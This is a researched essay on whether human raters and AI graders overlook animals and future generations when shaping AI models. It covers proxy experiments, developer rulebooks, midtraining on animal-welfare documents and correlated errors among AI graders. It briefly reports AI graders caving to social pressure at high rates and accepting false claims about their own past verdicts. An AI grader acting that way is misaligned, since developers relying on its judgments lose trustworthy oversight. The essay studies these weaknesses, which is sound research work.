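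The 81% is impressive, but the researchers ran that part of the experiment more than a year after the other two, so they didn't randomly assign people between it and them. Asking participants to take the next group's role also gives them a strong hint about which answer the experimenters hope for. The finding that a lone proxy doesn't help rests on one set of data, because the later paper reuses the urban Bangladesh results that Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) reported in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*.

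### From a bargaining table to a rating form

Raters usually work alone, so studies of individuals are a closer match. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had single players take the next person's standpoint before deciding. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

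Kuo and colleagues ran their own test in an online survey of about 950 people in Taiwan. Half first answered five open questions that led them to imagine future generations and take their part. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%. Another study they review found that a similar exercise didn't make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

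The donation result may matter less for raters than it seems. A rater who prefers the lentil curry doesn't pay for it or eat it, so rating is more like answering a survey than giving money away. But people also find it easiest to please a researcher when their choice requires no sacrifice. *Representatives of future generations as promoters of sustainability in corporate decision processes* (Bogacki and Letmathe, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which appointing a representative raised investment for future generations even when the representative lost money by arguing for it. That result is harder to explain as a wish to please the researchers.

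A developer could adapt the Dhaka procedure without assembling groups. Before comparing two pieces of advice about a landfill, a rater would write one sentence as someone who will drink the water in 150 years, saying what that person would ask for. The rater would then choose as usual. A second set of raters could write a sentence as the landfill's present owner, to check how much of any change in the choices comes from the exercise itself.

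The experiments were a favorable test of proxies for two reasons. First, everyone in the game knew exactly how much money the selfish option would cost the next group. The instructions stated this harm, h in the earlier formula a × w × h, and players could hardly overlook it, so the proxy probably worked mostly by raising the weight w. A rater judging a menu has no such figure for the harm to chickens. Second, the next group's interests were simple, since it wanted more money.

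Proxies may also favor their own group. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, in which people gave up more for future members of their own group and less for future outsiders. The second experiment used Japan and China as the groups. An American rater asked to speak for "future people" may well picture future Americans, although a leaking landfill or a warming climate will affect many others.

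*Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes a first attempt to use Future Design outside the laboratory, in a Japanese municipality. But none of the Future Design experiments involved animals. People can imagine someone else's need for clean water because they need it too. They are more likely to be wrong about what a chicken wants, so the experiments with hens and heavy doors would be useful there.

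### Writing the party into the rules

A written principle doesn't depend on any rater remembering it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists preventing its models "from causing serious harm to users or others" among its goals. "Others" covers people outside the conversation. Whether it also covers chickens is open to interpretation, and the harm from one wedding menu probably wouldn't count as "serious" in any case.

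OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue such goals on their own initiative. It wants them to follow instructions from OpenAI, then from the businesses that build on its models, then from users, within fixed limits. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI says the model should write it. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model instead opens with questions about whether the business is ethical.

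By the same reasoning, a model that answered the couple with a lecture on poultry farming would break the rules, but one that gave them their cheap menu and added that a lentil curry would spare 40 birds probably wouldn't. The rules allow a model to mention an absent party but don't guarantee that it will. A business can ask a model to do more, and a company's stated concern for animals did change what models booked in the travel test, but the animals' treatment then depends on who deploys the model.

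Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document about character and values, describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. A sentence about animals there could therefore influence far more answers than any one proxy rater. It might not reach every model, since Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has specialised ones that don't fully fit it.

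General wording leaves much to whoever applies it, but precise rules can also fail. Anthropic warns that people can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated, or follow them too rigidly. The principle suggested earlier, of mentioning avoidable harm to animals, would suit the wedding menu but would be callous in a reply to someone who asks how to cook a dying parent's favourite chicken soup.

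OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote their own rules. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic had help from outsiders and from several Claude models. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the general public, it should have produced a version that suits the public better. People who can't follow a document can't easily object that a party is missing from it.

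Public bodies can bring in interests that companies leave out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk, according to Brazilek and colleagues, who offer their travel test as a way to measure it. How much this helps depends on what the code requires of developers. A developer who only has to consider the risk could comply by writing a paragraph about it, while one who has to measure it would need a test and someone to decide what score is good enough.

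### Training on documents about animals

Developers can also try to instil concern for animals or future people before the raters start work. Midtraining comes between pre-training and the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a model on documents that look like ordinary pre-training text but contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence its later behaviour.

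Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), of CaML, tried this for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports and policy papers. The documents describe organisations that took welfare into account and got better results, and portray helpful AI assistants as naturally compassionate towards animals, but they don't urge anyone to care about animals.

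A program filled in each document's institution, subject and line of reasoning at random from prepared lists, so the research the documents report is invented. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. A developer who also wants an honest model should be uneasy about teaching it values through invented findings.

For comparison, they trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a similar number of questions and answers. Each question invited an answer that ignored animals, and the assistant gave a compassionate one instead. They then trained both versions further on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The table shows both models' scores on ANIMA (formerly AnimalHarmBench 2.0).

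| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage was gone after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. This comparison doesn't support the claim, in the paper's list of contributions, that the gains survive later fine-tuning. Commercial developers fine-tune on far more data, but they could also use far more documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varies the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens (pieces of words), while the animal documents came to about 5 million.

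The comparison has other weaknesses. The model learned from about 27 times as many document tokens as answer tokens, so the initial gap may reflect quantity more than format. The second version also gained 11 points from training that had nothing to do with animals, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures general skill at answering questions.

The choice of grader is a further problem, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. Models trained on documents that Grok-4-Fast or Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same templates scored 8–9 points lower. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini produces better training data, but the same gap would appear if Gemini gave higher scores to answers phrased like its own. Regrading the answers with a different model would be an easy check.

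The criterion that matters most for shared blind spots is whether the model mentions large-scale harm to animals unprompted. The version trained on documents did slightly worse on this than the one trained on questions and answers, but better at giving more weight to greater harms and at admitting uncertainty. The documents may therefore have improved how the model reasons about animals once they come up, without making it more likely to bring them up.

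The effects on other behaviour look mostly harmless. The animal documents never mentioned people, yet the model trained on them showed more compassion towards people than a model trained on documents about urban density. This difference lasted through later fine-tuning. Tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, resistance to misuse and general ability showed no significant change, though the researchers ran the safety tests only once per model and could have missed a small effect.

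In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary example answers after the documents greatly reduced the models' concern for animals, but reinforcement learning with a general-purpose reward model did not. The covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues would predict the second result if the reward model's scores were unrelated to concern for animals. Raters who overlook the chickens may therefore do less to undo this kind of training than a developer's choice of example answers does.

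The style of the documents also matters. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, trained models on sets of 100 short passages about animals, varying one feature of the writing between sets. Concrete sensory description and hedges such as "possibly" both weakened a model's preference for answers that favoured animals. Confident claims strengthened it in a small Llama model but had almost no effect in a larger Mistral one.

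This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use welfare scientists' own papers, because careful scientists hedge. Both models also preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of 50 questions before any of this training, so the passages mostly strengthened or weakened a preference the models had learned in pre-training. It is unclear how well the passages would work for a party that pre-training text hardly mentions.

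### By what right?

Nobody elected the proxies for animals and future people. They also lack authority in Coyne's sense, because no sample of humans is representative of chickens. Chickens can't dismiss a proxy who serves them badly, and everyone responsible will be dead before people living in 2150 can complain.

Proxies can also make honest mistakes. A proxy for chickens might reward every menu with free-range birds, although birds kept outdoors face predators and parasites that indoor birds avoid. A proxy for future people has to guess what they will be able to repair or cure. A human rater who misjudges what the couple want will eventually hear about it from dissatisfied users, but no comparable feedback corrects mistakes about animals or future people.

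Users may have the strongest complaint. If most proxies for animals are vegetarians who mark down every menu with meat, a couple who asked for cheap fried chicken will get recipes shaped by a small minority's ethics. They didn't ask for moral advice, and they may not realise that the model is steering them.

But leaving the chickens out is also a choice, made by whoever recruited the pool and wrote the instructions. It gives the birds' welfare no weight whenever it conflicts with price. Judging by the survey on speciesism, few people seem to hold that view, so giving animals a modest weight is arguably closer to public opinion than giving them none. How much a proxy imposes on users also depends on what the developer does with the ratings. If the model adds a one-line suggestion, the couple can ignore it and still get their menu, which they couldn't do if the model refused to plan one.

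Some institutions already let people speak for others who can't. Courts appoint guardians to represent children, and Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The guardian argues before a judge, who makes the final decision, and a Welsh public body can reject the commissioner's recommendation if it has a good reason.

These precedents support giving absent parties a voice more than giving them a fixed share of the votes. The Kochi proxies likewise had one voice in three and no veto. On a rating form, a proxy could write two sentences on behalf of the chickens, which ordinary raters would read before choosing a menu. If the raters still preferred the cheap chicken, they would have considered the birds first.

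The analogy with a court is imperfect, because a judge isn't supposed to have a stake in the case and human raters do. They belong to the species that eats the chickens and the generation that saves money on the landfill. An advocate has little influence over a jury that gains from ignoring them, as the lone ministers of the future found in Dhaka.

The philosopher Adrià Moret makes a more ambitious proposal about value learning, the attempt to have AI systems work out what to aim for from the preferences of those they affect. Moret would count the preferences of all sentient beings, not only humans. The argument extends a familiar one. If it would be arbitrary to count only the developers' preferences when a system affects everybody, it seems just as arbitrary to count only humans' preferences when the system also affects animals that can suffer.

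An opponent could reply that well-informed humans who thought carefully would give animals their due anyway, so counting humans is enough. But counting animals directly, with the right weight, should change little if the opponent is right, and it is the only other protection animals have if the opponent is wrong.

Choosing how much weight to give animals' preferences is the hard part. There are roughly three chickens alive for every person, so if every being had an equal say, chickens would outvote humans on most things. Giving chickens a smaller weight avoids that result, but humans would have to choose the weight and infer the chickens' preferences from how they behave.

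## Do AI graders notice what human raters miss?

An AI grader can apply a written principle to every answer, so it can catch an omission that someone has thought to write down. It is much less clear whether the grader catches anything else, because graders learn from human writing and ratings, and models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### How a grader turns rules into rewards

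An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model with instructions. The developer gives it a request, one or more answers, and general principles or a checklist, often called a rubric. The grader returns a score or picks the better answer. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these graders with conventional reward models, which may learn from millions of human judgments without anyone knowing exactly what they reward. Anyone can read and edit a grader's criteria, but developers check them against only a small set of human preferences.

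OpenAI combined the two in a method called rule-based rewards. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents it as a way to train safe behaviour "without extensive human data collection". As The Decoder describes it, a grader scores how well an answer follows each rule, and OpenAI adds a weighted sum of those scores to the output of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

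total reward = r + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here r is the helpfulness reward, s₁ is the grader's score on the first rule, and w₁ is that rule's weight. Suppose the reward model scores the cheap fried chicken wedding menu 0.5 higher than the lentil curry, and the grader gives the curry 1 and the chicken 0 on a rule about sparing animals. The curry wins only if the rule's weight is above 0.5, so a grader could notice the harm to chickens every time without changing which menu wins. OpenAI learned the weights from a small set of prompts for which it already knew the ideal type of answer. If none of those prompts had involved animals, the set would have given OpenAI no basis for weighting a rule about animals.

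### How much developers rely on graders

Claude ranks possible responses in line with its constitution, and Anthropic can use these rankings to train later models. The company has used related techniques since 2023, but according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, outside platforms still supply workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The description of this work doesn't give the share of comparisons that people made.

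OpenAI has disclosed even less. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists human trainers among GPT-5.6's data sources but says its training methods are undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also found it unclear exactly how the company acquires its data. Both developers have used AI graders and human raters, but outsiders can't tell in what proportion.

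### The case for a grader

An AI grader with a criterion about animals could check every answer for harm to them, even after grading thousands that day. Its training data also covers far more about poultry farms and foreign slurs than a typical rater has read.

Sodhi and colleagues describe a reward model, trained on people's judgments of how web pages looked, that preferred a page with an attractive layout and broken buttons. A checklist could probably fix this omission, since nobody would dispute that buttons should work and a grader told to test them could catch the fault.

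There seems to be no published test of whether naming a neglected party changes a grader's verdicts. The closest evidence comes from models that were choosing their own actions rather than grading someone else's answers. They drove over far fewer animals when the instructions included morality in the scoring, and booked fewer harmful outings when the company profile mentioned animals.

A direct test would have a grader compare the same pairs of menus under three sets of criteria: the developer's usual criteria, those criteria plus an instruction to consider everyone affected, and a version that names farmed animals. If only the third changed the verdicts, the grader would need someone else to identify the missing party. Researchers would then have to train a model on each set of verdicts, because it remains unclear, according to Sodhi and colleagues, how reliably editing a rubric improves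 the model trained with it.

### Reading what a reward model rewards

Graders can also help expose omissions in human ratings. Sodhi and colleagues trained a language model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a grader using the rubric agreed with an existing reward model. They did this for two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

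The published excerpt for ordinary users has eight categories, including relevance, concrete results, accuracy and tone, but none covers anyone outside the conversation. The experts' excerpt adds safety and ethics, including protecting privacy and not enabling harm, but it doesn't mention animals or future people. The experts' reward model also penalised extra tips that overshadowed the request, but not short ones at the end. After training, a model might therefore still add a single closing line about the lentil curry, but not a paragraph on poultry farming.

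This evidence suggests a blind spot, but the two groups judged different prompts, so the difference between the rubrics doesn't come from the people alone. The rubrics for ordinary users were also only about 76% accurate, and a concern that affects one comparison in a thousand would barely change that figure. The method could therefore easily leave out a rare concern even if the reward model has learned it.

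### Different graders, similar mistakes

A second grader is a useful check on the first only if the two make different mistakes. Two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right, so researchers have to subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from this measure:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

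"Observed" is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models, each with 90% accuracy, would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement, then applied it to 130 models. More capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

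These similarities affect grading. Kim and colleagues showed that a grader tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues tested nine graders and found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the grader and the marks it received. Some of those marks were deserved, since the models most like the graders were often more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study used questions with known answers, and it doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher marks. But the same mechanism would apply to omissions, since a grader that overlooks the chickens would not mark down an answer for leaving them out.

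Newer graders still have the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had graders choose the better of two answers on 400 general pairs and 300 pairs about safety. The first four columns of figures below are for the general pairs.

| Graders | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent graders | Accuracy of majority | Accuracy of majority, safety pairs |
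|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% | 68% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% | 71% |

The three most accurate graders came from three different companies, but by the earlier formula for correlated errors, they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Adding weak models increased independence, because weak and strong graders tended to fail on different pairs. Including the weak models gave the best majority vote on the safety pairs but not on the general ones.

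The correlation of 0.56 may overstate how often the graders were wrong together, because an error here means disagreeing with the dataset's label, and some labels may be wrong. If 5% were wrong, three graders with 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.56 even if their real mistakes were independent, because all three would usually disagree with the same bad labels. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker graders, whose many real mistakes would mask the effect. On the safety pairs, the label may simply reflect a different judgment. Either way, a developer learns little more from consulting all three graders than from consulting one.

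It isn't clear why the graders are so alike. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further reinforcement learning on preferences, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this kind of training doesn't seem enough to explain the similarity. Shared pre-training text is another plausible cause.

Neither more reasoning nor written criteria reliably prevents AI graders from sharing errors. When Kohli had nine models reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that graders from different vendors still shared errors when they followed written rubrics, and tended to give lower marks than human raters did. Overly literal reading, shared training and conventions that the rubric left unstated could all contribute, but the data couldn't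 separate their effects.

### Grading when people disagree

Most of these tests assume one right answer, which open-ended requests, such as planning a wedding menu, don't have. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, and 25 for each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared the average ratings with scores from language models, reward models and AI graders. All three sets of scores matched the human ratings less closely when the raters disagreed or considered the answers similar in quality.

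Some of that decline would happen with any grader. Suppose a grader's scores correlate at 0.6 with people's ratings across good and bad answers. If researchers keep only answers whose human ratings vary half as much, the correlation falls to about 0.35, although the grader hasn't changed. This is still a problem in practice, because a reward model may score one of two equally popular menus higher, and training will then favour that menu even though people on average don't prefer it. Even a grader that matched the average human rating perfectly would repeat an omission that most of the raters made.

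Jiang and colleagues also found that different models often write similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Collecting candidate answers from several models may therefore add little variety, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 21 models suggested.

### Can people and graders check each other?

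In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that people will explain choices they never made, so asking raters for their reasons may not reveal what they noticed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a page showed the answer they had picked and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, it showed the rejected answer instead.

Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. After one participant chose an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

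The swaps were hard to spot because the page no longer showed both answers. Some people may also have noticed without saying so, since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. The experiment makes written reasons weaker evidence of what a rater had in mind, which matters for remedies that rely on them. A rater who writes that a menu is kinder to chickens may have thought of this only when asked to explain. The experiment doesn't show that the raters' original choices were bad.

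Wu then calmly told 15 AI graders that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, while the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. The graders could still see their earlier answers in the conversation. When those answers contained only a letter, without reasoning, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

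Wu concludes that the graders were matching text rather than monitoring their own judgments. That fits those four models, but six others remained nearly perfect without the reasoning. Social pressure had a more general effect. When Wu said that the other answer was much better and asked the grader to reconsider, the 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. They included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current graders may be harder to sway.

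Human raters and AI graders should therefore each judge before seeing the other's verdict, as raters do on the PrivacyAlign form. A developer can then examine the pairs on which they disagree.

This procedure can't reveal a harm that both people and AI graders overlook. Suppose two checkers each miss a harm in 20% of the answers that contain it. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 4% of those answers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, both miss it in 13%. The correlation between people and AI graders may be lower than that, but nobody seems to have measured how often they overlook the same absent party.

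High overall agreement is also weak reassurance. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy on separate test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A harm that appears in far fewer than 10% of comparisons could also go unnoticed.

### Which omissions a grader can repair

An AI grader is most likely to help when human raters overlook an affected party through inattention and the developer can name that party. A general instruction to consider everyone affected is less reliable, because the model has to work out who that includes. In the MANTA tests, models almost never raised the welfare of sardines unprompted, so a grader built on one of them might leave sardines out too.

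When raters lack knowledge, a grader can supply facts that appear in its training text, such as the meaning of a Kenyan slur. It can't supply details of how one wholesaler's birds live if nobody has written about them. The developer would have to give it that information or let it search for records.

Giving the chickens too little weight is harder to fix. A grader told to consider them must still decide how much they count against the couple's budget, and it may take that weight from the same human writing and ratings that undervalued them. Setting the weight by rule makes the decision explicit, but the result then depends on what the developer wrote down. In June 2026, OpenAI described training a model on traits that included "universal fairness" and concern for human welfare. A grader applying the human welfare trait would have no instruction to count the chickens, and could apply it consistently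 to every menu while leaving them out.
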